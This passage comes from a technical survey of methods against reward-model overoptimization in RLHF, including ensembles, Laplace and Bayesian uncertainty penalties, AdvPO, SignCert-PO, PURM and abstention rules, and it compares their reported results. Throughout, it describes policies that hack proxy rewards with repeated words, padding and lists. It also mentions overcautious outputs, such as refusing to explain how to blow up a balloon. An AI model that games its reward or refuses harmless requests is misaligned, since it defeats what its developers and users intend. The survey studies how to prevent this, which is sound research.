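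Without a penalty, the gold score fell at large n. Both penalties raised it, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at low divergence. The penalty must have produced this gain, since there was only one model. But the experiment doesn't show that the gain came from measuring uncertainty well, because it included no cruder penalty, such as one on length, for comparison.

Averaging several proxies without a penalty also clearly beat the single proxy, and averaging with the Laplace penalty did best, so both averaging and the penalty helped. It is hard to say which helped more because the paper presents the results only as graphs.

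The combined method computes the uncertainty of the average score from the Laplace variances Λ₁, …, Λ_K of the K proxies:

u = (1/K) √(Λ₁ + … + Λ_K).

With five proxies, each with a standard deviation of 1, u is 0.45. The formula assumes that the proxies' errors are independent, although they all start from one pretrained model and learn from the same labels. If their errors were identical, the correct value would be 1. The formula also leaves out disagreement between the proxies, so scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1 would receive almost no penalty if each proxy's own Laplace variance were small.

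The paper gives an example of the failure these penalties are meant to prevent. The team trained a policy for thousands of steps against an unpenalized proxy, then asked it to name a company that gives back to the community. The answer degenerated into phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". It scored 7.1 under the proxy and −0.9 under the gold model. The team reports in the conclusion that Laplace-LoRA also helps in reinforcement learning, but the results section covers only best-of-n.

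A newer Bayesian method has passed a similar but shorter test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models built on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 1,000 prompts. The plain Bradley-Terry model's selected responses had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores. The Bayesian model's selections had the highest gold scores. The test stopped at 405 responses per prompt, or about 5 nats.

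In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on one shared network to save memory and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy and the proxies were OPT language models with 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model was an OPT model with 6.7 billion.

The gold score rose and then fell when the policy was trained against a single ordinary proxy, in 15-epoch PPO runs averaged over three seeds. The three-headed model avoided most of that decline and reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models, while using less memory and training time. The main comparison doesn't include the mean of the heads, so it can't show whether taking the lowest score worked better than averaging would have. Ahmed and colleagues chose the minimum partly because Coste and colleagues had found that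 a tuned penalty worked no better.

### Weaker results with newer models

The least favourable gold-reward results for ensembles come from Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and following the AlpacaFarm instructions that Coste and colleagues had used. The gold judge was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for some policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for others. The baseline was a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

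The ensemble had three proxies, and its reward was their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The table also includes AdvPO, a 2024 method that estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last layer and its training data, and SignCert-PO, the team's own method. The figures are win rates, in percent, against reference responses:

| Task and policy | Before training | Plain GRPO variant | Penalized ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
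|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single proxy in all four cases. On instructions it did better, but only because training against a single proxy made the policy worse than it was at the start, while training against the ensemble left it about the same.

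The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ensembles. Each member was smaller than the single proxy, and Coste and colleagues had found three members too few. Ono and colleagues list the settings they searched for the other methods, but none for the ensemble's penalty weight. The members' size does not explain the failure, though, because three full-sized proxies scored 5.9 percent with the smallest policy, against 6.1 percent for the three smaller ones. A sample summary from that policy consists largely of the word "help" repeated, and the gold model rated it far below the reference. The proxies had probably all learned to overrate such text, in which case the problem could not be detected from their disagreement.

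SignCert-PO estimates uncertainty from a single reward model, without its training data. The reward is a weighted sum of the entries in the response's embedding h, so the advantage A of a response depends on how far h lies from the group's average embedding, h̄. The smallest change in the weights that could flip the sign of A has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ. For example, if A is 0.6 and the distance is 3, Δ is 0.2. With ε = 0.1 the advantage shrinks to 0.3, and with ε = 0.3 it becomes −0.3, so training lowers the probability of a response that the reward model favoured. The method sets ε in each batch so that it reverses the updates for a chosen share of responses. The best share for the 1-billion-parameter policy was 40 percent.

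Little of the gain came from the embedding distance, the part of the formula that might detect unfamiliar responses. When Ono and colleagues dropped it, so that the method moved every advantage towards zero by the same amount, the smallest policy still scored 54.3 percent, keeping about 85 percent of the full method's improvement over plain training. Ignoring or reversing updates from small advantages evidently helps, whether or not they come from unfamiliar text.

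Stopping the plain method early would have achieved nearly as much as SignCert-PO. The plain method's win rate peaked at 55.8 percent before falling to 21.0, though a developer without a gold model wouldn't know when to stop. Increasing the number of comparisons fivefold from 116,000 raised the plain method's final win rate to 63.3 percent, slightly above what SignCert-PO achieved with the original data.

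For the largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, plain training raised the win rate on summaries from 46.4 to 87.3 percent, and SignCert-PO reached 89.0 percent. Each figure comes from a single run. Overoptimization did little damage for SignCert-PO to correct at this size, even though the proxy reward model had only about 1 billion parameters.

### Fresh labels between rounds

Another way to deal with an unreliable reward model is to label the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this four times with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and the gold model used by Coste and colleagues. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and a policy was trained for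 6,000 PPO steps against a newly trained proxy. Most results are averages over eight seeds.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below its starting level once the policy had moved far enough. In runs where the policy restarted from its original weights, the score stayed positive at the same distance by the fourth round, however the data were combined. Training the proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best.

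Part of that improvement comes from having more data. Gao and colleagues had found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and the first round had only 1,000. But proxies trained on just the latest 1,000 comparisons were also much better than the first round's, so labeling the policy's current outputs helped too.

Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from successive rounds. With the smaller proxies, averaging the models' scores gave no significant gain over using only the latest model. With 160-million-parameter proxies, using either the mean or the worst-case score improved results substantially, and by the fourth round both came close to the result from pooling all the data. Unlike the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, these had members that each learned from a different policy's responses.

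Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method the team used, and the gains shrank after the third round. Average scores also hid part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and the gap between them widened again at high divergence in every round, even where the averages were close.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. Developers who wait for the next batch of labels to correct an exploited reward model may therefore have to discard the policy too.

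### Limits of the simulated judge

All these experiments measure quality by the gold model's scores, so they count its errors as quality. If the gold model and every proxy overrate padded answers, a policy that learns to pad will appear to improve. Such shared errors are likely, because the proxies learn from the gold model's labels and all the models start from language models trained on similar text. Ahmed and colleagues even used a gold model from the same family as the proxies. The Coste, Yang and Wolf studies all used the same gold model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used three different ones.

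Ono and colleagues checked their results with a judge from an unrelated model family, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. It ranked the methods for the smallest policy in the same order, but the win rate fell from 60.0 to 43.7 percent for SignCert-PO and from 47.0 to 25.1 percent for AdvPO. The check supports the ranking of the methods more than the size of any gain. The ranking may be less stable on open-ended tasks, where the two outside judges that Afrin and Shihab compared tended to rank responses in conflicting orders.

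Experimenters also partly control the gap between the proxy and gold models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the severity of hacking depended on how far the two disagreed. An experiment with tiny proxies, noisy labels or little data will produce severe overoptimization, which leaves plenty of room for a remedy to help.

The random label noise makes the test easier for ensembles. Suppose the gold model always prefers the correct one of two answers. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, the best-fitting reward model still ranks every pair correctly and assigns each correct answer a 75 percent probability of being preferred. Now suppose annotators instead choose the wrong answer whenever it is longer, which is the case in a quarter of the pairs. The best-fitting model then ranks all of those pairs wrongly, with full confidence, and so does every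 member of the ensemble. Both datasets have 25 percent label noise, but only the random noise leads ensemble members to make different errors, which averaging can cancel and disagreement can reveal. Human errors are often systematic, as in the length example, and Eisenstein and colleagues got less favourable results when they trained ensembles on human preferences.

The experimenters also used the gold score to choose their settings, which a developer without a gold model can't do. Coste and colleagues chose each method's KL penalty by its final gold score. For best-of-n, they reported the penalty weight that performed best, although they found that many others worked. Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuning masks badly calibrated variances, which is the fault that matters here.

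Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold win rate on the evaluation prompts themselves. This can matter a lot, because the best setting for one policy can be no better than plain training for another, or even worse. Reversing 40 percent of updates gave the smallest Pythia policy its win rate of 60.0 percent, while reversing 10 percent gave 20.3 percent, no better than plain training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the same task, reversing 10 percent worked best, and reversing 40 percent gave 60.1 percent, almost seven points below plain training.

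Experiments can avoid a learned judge by using problems with known answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests best-of-n with an uncertainty penalty on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of reasoning tasks, where the selected response can be checked against an answer key. This removes the gold model's errors from the measurement but leaves out open-ended writing, where padding and flattery are most likely to mislead a reward model.

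## Training experiments with human preference data

Experiments with human preference data avoid the artificial label noise of simulated experiments, but their results are harder to measure. The trained policy's responses have no gold score, so they need new judgments, which most studies get from another language model.

An uncertainty penalty can also appear to help for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty. It may keep the policy closer to its starting model, which a stronger KL penalty would also do. The gain may come from averaging an ensemble's rewards, which can beat a single reward model without any uncertainty penalty. Or the evaluator may make the same mistakes as the reward model. A convincing comparison therefore tunes the KL penalty for every method, includes the ensemble mean as a baseline, and uses an evaluator that was not trained on the same preference data.

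### Ensembles with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, pretrained 15 T5 language models, five each with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and their sample of web text. The team fine-tuned each model five times per task, which produced the 25 reward models mentioned earlier for each task and size.

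Summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant were the two tasks that used human comparisons. In the third task, the policy summarized news articles, and the reward model scored whether the article supported the summary. That reward model learned from pairs of texts labelled by whether one supports the other.

The team used two evaluators. One was the largest T5 model, fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models. The other was PaLM 2 Large, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2 Large compared each response with one from the starting policy, eight times with the pair in each order, and the team used the majority result.

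Reward models disagreed more about selected responses when they shared less of their training. On Reddit summaries, picking the best of 64 according to a 3-billion-parameter reward model raised that model's average score from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model gave the selected summaries an average of 2.63, and those from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. The apparent gain was therefore about a tenth smaller when only the fine-tuning seed differed, and nearly a quarter smaller when the pretraining seed differed too.

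The ensembles had five members each. In a pretraining ensemble, every member came from a different pretraining run, while the members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared one. The table gives the percentage of Reddit posts for which the best of 64 summaries scored higher than one from the starting policy, according to the T5 evaluator:

| 3-billion-parameter reward models | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
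|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

The average single model scored 85.3 percent. Using different pretraining runs improved the results more than changing the rule for combining scores. The plain mean was the best rule, although the pessimistic rules did slightly better on this task with the smallest reward models.

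For reinforcement learning, the team trained a separate policy to near convergence at each of several KL penalty strengths. This allows a fairer comparison than a single setting, because each method can be judged at its own best strength. On the assistant task, the highest average scores from the T5 evaluator were:

| Reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Same, minus standard deviation | Pretraining ensemble, mean | Same, minus standard deviation |
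|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 770 million | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 3 billion | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.65 | 2.69 |

Averaging five models raised the score by 0.07 to 0.46 points. Subtracting the standard deviation then changed it by less than 0.1 in either direction, with no consistent pattern. Each setting has only one value, so differences that small could be due to chance.

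Ensembles made a weak KL penalty less harmful. With 220-million-parameter reward models and a KL penalty of 0.025, the score was −0.35 for a single model, 0.04 for the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble and 1.22 for the mean of a pretraining ensemble. Even with the pretraining ensemble, the policy overoptimized, since the same ensemble reached 1.75 with a stronger KL penalty. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowered the pretraining ensemble's score to 0.64.

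The PaLM 2 evaluations covered only policies trained or selected with the largest reward models. They also favored ensembles over single models, and in best-of-n sampling the difference was statistically significant on both tasks. The advantage of pretraining ensembles over fine-tuning ensembles was significant for Reddit summaries but not for assistant replies. In reinforcement learning, the PaLM 2 evaluations showed more overoptimization than the T5 evaluations did, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can therefore miss some overoptimization.

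### Flaws that survived averaging

The team then looked for ways in which the trained policies' responses differed sharply from both the starting policy's and the preference data. With 770-million-parameter reward models and the mean of a pretraining ensemble, they found five:

- Assistant replies took the form of lists about half the time, compared with about 8 percent of responses in the preference data.
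- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of characters that a Reddit summary shared with its post also doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries left out most of the numbers.

The preference data only partly explain these changes. Annotators slightly favoured longer Reddit summaries and more copying, and training amplified both preferences far beyond the range in the data. Lists, however, were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the reward models seem to have acquired their preference for lists by extrapolating from something else. Not all five ensemble members shared this preference, since the paper reports a rise to about 50 percent for only three of them. The policy trained on the ensemble's mean showed the same pattern as those three.

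Ensembles gave only small gains on the news task, and varying the pretraining had little effect. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimizing for factual support alone leads every reward model to favor summaries that make few specific claims, since these contain little that the article could fail to support.

They cite earlier work on ensembles in general to explain why disagreement among the reward models did not expose these flaws. Ensemble members disagree usefully near the boundary between better and worse examples, but too little far from the training data. Training can push a policy away from that boundary, into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect the same weakness in Monte Carlo dropout and other methods that do not measure distance from the data.

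For example, suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence in a summary. With L extra sentences, their mean is L and their standard deviation is 0.16L. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.84L, so the policy still gains by adding sentences. The disagreement grows with distance from the data, but the reward grows faster. A penalty on the variance would eventually stop this gain because it grows with L², but with a weight of 1 the penalized reward doesn't peak until 20 extra sentences.

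The training data contain many lists, so another list should not be unfamiliar to a reward model. It is abnormal for half of all replies to be lists, but an uncertainty estimate made separately for each response cannot detect this.

### Uncertainty about the whole policy

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, developed a method that works with averages over the policy's responses. The method, AdvPO, needs only one reward model. It treats the reward as φᵀe, where e is the last-layer embedding of a response and φ the fitted weights, and summarizes the training data in the matrix

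M = λI + Σ eeᵀ,

where the sum runs over every response in the comparisons. The uncertainty of one reward is b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), which is the formula for a Bayesian linear head with a scale factor b.

Many methods subtract such a term from each reward. AdvPO instead compares the policy with a set of reference responses, such as the preferred ones in the dataset. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the references, so the policy's advantage in reward is φᵀg. An adversary may replace φ with any weights φ′ that satisfy

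(φ′ − φ)ᵀM(φ′ − φ) ≤ b².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest advantage it can reach is

φᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

AdvPO trains the policy to maximize this value, minus the usual KL penalty. For a single response, this amounts to subtracting b·eᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g) from the reward. If half of the policy's replies are lists and few of the references are, g includes that difference. A response loses reward if it moves the policy's average further in a poorly covered direction, and gains reward if it moves the average back.

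Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each response. For example, suppose the training data contain no information about legal language, so M is 1 in that direction. Half of the policy's responses have 3 units more of it than the references, and half have 3 units less. If the references are at zero, the average penalty is 3b when each response is penalized, but zero under AdvPO. If the reward model overvalues legal language, it overrates the first half and underrates the second by the same amount, so the average reward is right. Once training starts to favour the overrated half, g moves away from zero and AdvPO's penalty becomes positive.

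A weakness of AdvPO's matrix M is that it counts each response separately, although a comparison only provides information about how two responses differ. Suppose 100 training pairs consist of legal letters, each with one unit of legal language. These comparisons provide no information about how to value legal language, so with λ = 1 a Bayesian linear head would keep its uncertainty of 1.0 in that direction. With M, the 200 responses reduce that uncertainty to 0.07 before scaling by b.

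The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and human preferences for assistant replies and Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders. When its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost, in percent, on 200 assistant prompts and 100 Reddit posts:

| AdvPO against | Replies: won | Replies: lost | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost |
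|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75 | 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55 | 39 |
| Last-layer penalty on each response | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67 | 30 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74 | 17 |
| Penalized ensemble of three smaller models | 43.0 | 30.5 | 77 | 20 |
| Penalized ensemble of five LoRA adapters | 65.5 | 19.0 | 84 | 16 |

AdvPO's large margin over plain PPO on summaries comes mostly from the reference responses. AdvPO without references lost to the full method about as heavily as plain PPO did. Comparing AdvPO with PPO that also used references best isolates the effect of uncertainty, and AdvPO won those comparisons 55 to 39 and 35.5 to 25. Either margin alone could plausibly be chance, though both favor AdvPO.

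The penalized ensembles fared no better against AdvPO than plain PPO did, and the LoRA ensemble fared much worse. This evidence is indirect because the paper doesn't report matches between the ensembles and plain PPO. Each member of the first ensemble also had only 3 billion parameters, while the single reward model had 7 billion. The paper doesn't include a baseline that uses either ensemble's mean without the penalty, so it is impossible to tell whether the members or the penalty caused the poor results.

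The KL penalty was 0.05 throughout, so a better setting might have helped plain PPO. Zhang and colleagues also used different rules to choose the final policies. For PPO, they took the version with the highest reward on validation prompts, which may favour one that has already exploited the reward model. For AdvPO, they required a high reward without a continuous increase in uncertainty. Some of AdvPO's advantage could therefore come from stopping earlier. That would still be a useful way to use the uncertainty estimate, and it requires no gold model. In later simulated tests by Ono and colleagues, AdvPO clearly helped the smallest policy but lowered another's win rate on summaries.

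### A KL penalty weighted by uncertainty

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, used uncertainty to adjust the KL penalty instead of the reward. If σ is the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores for a response, the policy receives

r(x, y) − βσ(x, y) log [π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)].

If β is 0.1 and a response has become 20 times as likely as it was under the starting model, the response loses 0.06 points when σ is 0.2 and 0.60 points when σ is 2. An ordinary KL penalty would subtract 0.30 points in both cases.

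The ensemble had ten linear heads, each with 2,048 weights, on one frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It took up about 9 gigabytes, instead of the 90 that ten separate models would need. But all ten heads were trained on the same embeddings and comparisons. The loss for a linear head has no separate local minima, so fully trained heads would agree wherever the data determine the reward. Any disagreement there comes from unfinished training, while disagreement in directions that the data do not cover comes from the random starting weights.

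The theory uses the variance σ² instead of σ, and the paper's formula for the resulting policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/(βσ²)), then rescales. This formula cannot be right in general, because its result depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. For two responses that start at 50 percent each, with equal rewards, variances of 1 and 4, and β = 1, the formula gives the less uncertain response a probability of 98 percent if both rewards are 5, but 50 percent if both are 0. Solving the optimization directly gives 74 percent in both cases, so the penalty moves the policy away from uncertain responses even when rewards are equal.

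In the experiment, GPT-2 continued the opening words of film reviews with at most ten tokens. Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 policies with ordinary PPO and 40 with the weighted penalty, and adjusted β so that both groups ended at the same KL divergence. An 8-billion-parameter reward model then scored them:

| Policies | Average score | Standard deviation between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.19 | 0.04 |
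| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Weighted KL penalty | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The weighted penalty made results more consistent but lost 80 percent of the average improvement. It also may not have achieved its main aim of reducing the risk of ending up worse than the starting model. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 39 percent of the policies trained with the weighted penalty fall below 0.19, compared with about 27 percent of the ordinary ones. The penalty helps only in the worst cases, where the lowest 5 percent of policies would score below about 0.04 with it and below about −0.06 without it.

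*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the 2025 follow-up, trained 80 policies per method and extended the tests to models with up to 7 billion parameters. Policies trained with the weighted penalty again varied less in score. For the larger models, however, the rewards came from language models asked to rate a text's aesthetic value as an interval, such as 40 to 70. The training reward was a random number from that interval, and the midpoint, 55 in this example, was treated as the true reward. This noise averages to zero for every text, so the reward has no systematic flaw for a policy to exploit. The evaluator was also the same model that supplied the rewards.

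### Overlapping reward distributions

The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM) has a mean-variance head, which learns the mean r and standard deviation s of each reward from ordinary comparisons. To decide how uncertain a response is, PURM measures how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of up to 10,000 earlier responses. For two responses, the overlap is

√(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(r₁ − r₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))).

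Averaging over the earlier responses gives the uncertainty u, and the policy receives r − 10u. Here is the overlap of four responses with a typical one that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Mean reward | Standard deviation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.54 |

Among the responses with a high mean, the measure works as intended, because the larger standard deviation gives the larger overlap. But it rates an ordinary response as highly uncertain just because many others have similar rewards, and gives a lower value to a response with ten times the standard deviation. A response that gets an unusually high score by exploiting the reward model would receive almost no penalty if its standard deviation were small.

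The paper reports that average overlap was 48 to 110 percent higher on mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese texts than on ordinary chat. This may be because the model detects unfamiliar material, or because it gives similar rewards to all responses of an unfamiliar kind, which would raise the overlap even if the standard deviations stayed the same.

The team split several preference datasets in half, training the reward models on one half and the evaluator on the other. The reward models had 8 billion parameters and the policy, trained with PPO, had 3 billion. The evaluator's scores for the policy trained on the plain reward model began to fall after about 1,500 steps. An ensemble of five reward models delayed the fall slightly, while PURM delayed it to about 3,000 steps and reached the highest score. By the end of training, the policy trained on the plain reward model answered a question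 about how much alcohol is safe to drink with a lecture on legal and moral responsibility, while the policy trained with PURM gave guidelines.

PURM without the penalty did only slightly better than the plain model, so the penalty probably caused most of the delay. With ten times the usual penalty, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The paper doesn't specify the KL penalty or whether the ensemble's disagreement affected its reward. Since the evaluator was trained on the same datasets, it could also share the reward models' errors, as the T5 evaluator apparently did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment.

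### A Bayesian reward model without a penalty

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* tries to remove shared flaws from the reward itself. It writes the reward as a sum over 1,024 factors,

r = Σ θ_k Φ_k,

where θ_k is how strongly factor k appears in the response and Φ_k is a weight common to all responses. Both are random quantities that cannot be negative, and a prior favours values near zero. The model learns distributions for both, with θ meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty and Φ epistemic uncertainty. If most weights shrink to almost nothing, features such as length should have less influence.

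The method reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.49 with a plain Bradley-Terry model to 0.12 on comparisons where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. This is direct evidence that it reduces one of the flaws that remain after averaging. A drawback of the non-negative weights is that a factor can never lower the reward. Responses gain reward for activating one of the most heavily weighted factors, which GPT-5 interpreted as poor handling of safety questions, including a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon.

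The loss gives a weight of 0.00001 to the terms that pull the distributions towards the prior, whereas Bayes' rule would give the term for an individual response's factors a weight of 1. The estimated spreads are therefore not guaranteed to be calibrated. The paper describes no uncertainty penalty during PPO, so any improvement in the policy would have to come from a better average reward.

The team trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies and tested them on eight benchmarks. The paper reports that the average score rose from 62.8 to 75.0 percent for the first policy and from 55.7 to 62.3 percent for the second. But the individual starting scores average 67.5 and 62.1 percent, so the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the first policy's gain comes from one trivia test and one reading comprehension test. For the second policy, four of the five other reward-modelling methods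 had higher averages.

On difficult open-ended prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the first trained policy in 50 percent of cases and its starting model in 22 percent. Two human experts compared 50 pairs and, on average, preferred the policy in 51 percent and the starting model in 31 percent. These evaluators did not learn from the training preferences, so the policy probably improved. But the comparison does not include a policy trained with a plain reward model, so the improvement could come from PPO in general.

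### Penalties that gave no benefit

Yan and colleagues introduced reward-robust RLHF in 2024. It trains a reward model with several heads and, as a precaution, balances the model's ordinary reward against the lowest reward from any head. In PURM's 2025 training test, the policy began to exploit this reward at about 1,500 steps, as early as it did with a plain reward model. The multi-head model was also less accurate than the plain model in three of four RewardBench categories, so less accurate rewards may have cancelled any benefit from the added caution. PURM's developers ran this test on a competing method, and Yan and colleagues might have chosen better settings.

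The simulated experiments by Ono and colleagues in 2026 gave a similar result, with a penalized ensemble doing worse than a single reward model on summaries. Neither study shows whether the plain mean of the same heads or models would have done better. The comparisons with human preference data differ widely in such controls:

| Comparison | KL penalty tuned for each method | Plain ensemble mean included | Evaluator independent of the preference data |
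|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Yes, over several strengths | Yes | PaLM 2 yes, T5 no |
| AdvPO | No, fixed at 0.05 | No | Yes, GPT-4 and human annotators |
| Weighted KL penalty (2024) | Matched by final divergence | No | Unclear |
| PURM and reward-robust RLHF | Not stated | Unclear | No, other half of the same datasets |
| Bayesian non-negative rewards | Not stated | No | Yes, benchmarks, GPT-4.1 and two experts |

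Only Eisenstein and colleagues included all three controls, and their results support averaging reward models from different pretraining runs rather than penalizing disagreement between them. They tested only ensembles, with reward models of at most 3 billion parameters. AdvPO and PURM may still provide a benefit that an ensemble's standard deviation cannot, but nobody has compared either method with the mean of a pretraining ensemble at a well-chosen KL penalty.

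## Abstention, when an uncertain reward is discarded or referred onward

A pessimistic rule lowers an uncertain reward, but the policy still trains on it. The pipeline can instead abstain, by discarding the reward or by getting one from a better judge. Abstaining loses a training example or requires a call to a slower judge, so the pipeline needs a rule for when a score is too uncertain to use.

### When declining costs less than answering

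Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition errors, determines when a model should decline to answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for any loss function. Under it, a model should decline when the expected loss from answering is at least c, the cost of declining.

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the expected loss from answering is the probability of being wrong. If abstaining has a loss of c = 0.2, a reward model comparing two responses should answer only when it gives one of them a probability above 0.8 of being better. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the model doesn't need the exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If c is above 0.5, the model should never abstain, since even a random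 guess is right half the time.

The 100 pairs from the earlier calibration example show what miscalibration does to this rule. The reward model gave average probabilities of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 to groups of 40, 30 and 30 pairs, while annotators agreed with it on 55, 60 and 70 percent of them. Suppose a perfect judge is available at a cost of 0.2 per pair:

| Rule | Pairs referred | Errors kept | Total cost |
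|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 39 | 39 |
| Chow's rule with the model's probabilities | 70 | 9 | 23 |
| Chow's rule with the true rates | 100 | 0 | 20 |

The model keeps the 30 pairs it is most confident about. Its confidence scores imply three errors among them, but it makes nine. Chow's rejection rule assumes that the true probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work that showed the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a separate threshold for each domain.

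A fixed c also assumes that the better judge helps equally in every case. When two summaries divide annotators evenly, any judge will disagree with a randomly chosen annotator half the time. If each referral adds 0.1 to the loss, referring these summaries raises the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.6. But if the reward model can only guess between two Estonian letters, and the better judge errs on 10 percent of such pairs, referral lowers the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.2. A pipeline should therefore refer cases with high epistemic uncertainty, rather than every case with a probability near one half.

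### A missing reward is not a zero

A pipeline can respond to an uncertain reward in four ways:

- drop the sample, so that the response has no direct effect on the update
- shrink its weight, as Pan and colleagues do with the advantages in UARM
- replace the score, for example with the pessimistic reward that Hahami and colleagues derive
- ask a stronger judge and use its verdict

Dropping a sample is easy to get wrong in code. Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt. The reward model gives the first three 1, 1 and 0, and abstains on the fourth. Before any scaling, the advantages depend on what the pipeline does next:

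| Treatment of the fourth response | Group mean | First three advantages | Fourth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score it 0 | 0.50 | +0.50, +0.50, −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Drop it | 0.67 | +0.33, +0.33, −0.67 | none |
| Refer it, and the judge gives 1 | 0.75 | +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | +0.25 |

A score of 0 pushes the fourth response down by 0.5, as if the reward model had scored it as wrong. If the reward model abstains mostly on unusual responses, the policy learns to avoid them, including the good ones. Dropping the fourth response removes this direct push, although updates from the other three can still affect it through the shared weights.

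Some training software requires a number for every response, even one whose reward was discarded. In a group of four, replacing the discarded reward with the mean of the other three, 0.67, gives that response an advantage of zero. But the replacement also lowers the group's standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.41. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the other three updates become about 15 percent larger than if the pipeline had dropped the response.

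Shrinking an uncertain reward causes a similar problem, because it can make a response either more or less likely. If four responses all score 4 and the pipeline halves one score to 2, training makes that response less likely. If all four score −4, halving one score to −2 makes that response more likely. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, so the pipeline should shrink the advantage instead, since halving the advantage simply halves the push on the response.

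*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) introduces a "Reliability Filter" that reduces the influence of rewards in proportion to the reward model's uncertainty and the inconsistency of human annotations. Combining the two guards against both sources of error, but it also weakens rewards when annotators disagree only because their tastes differ.

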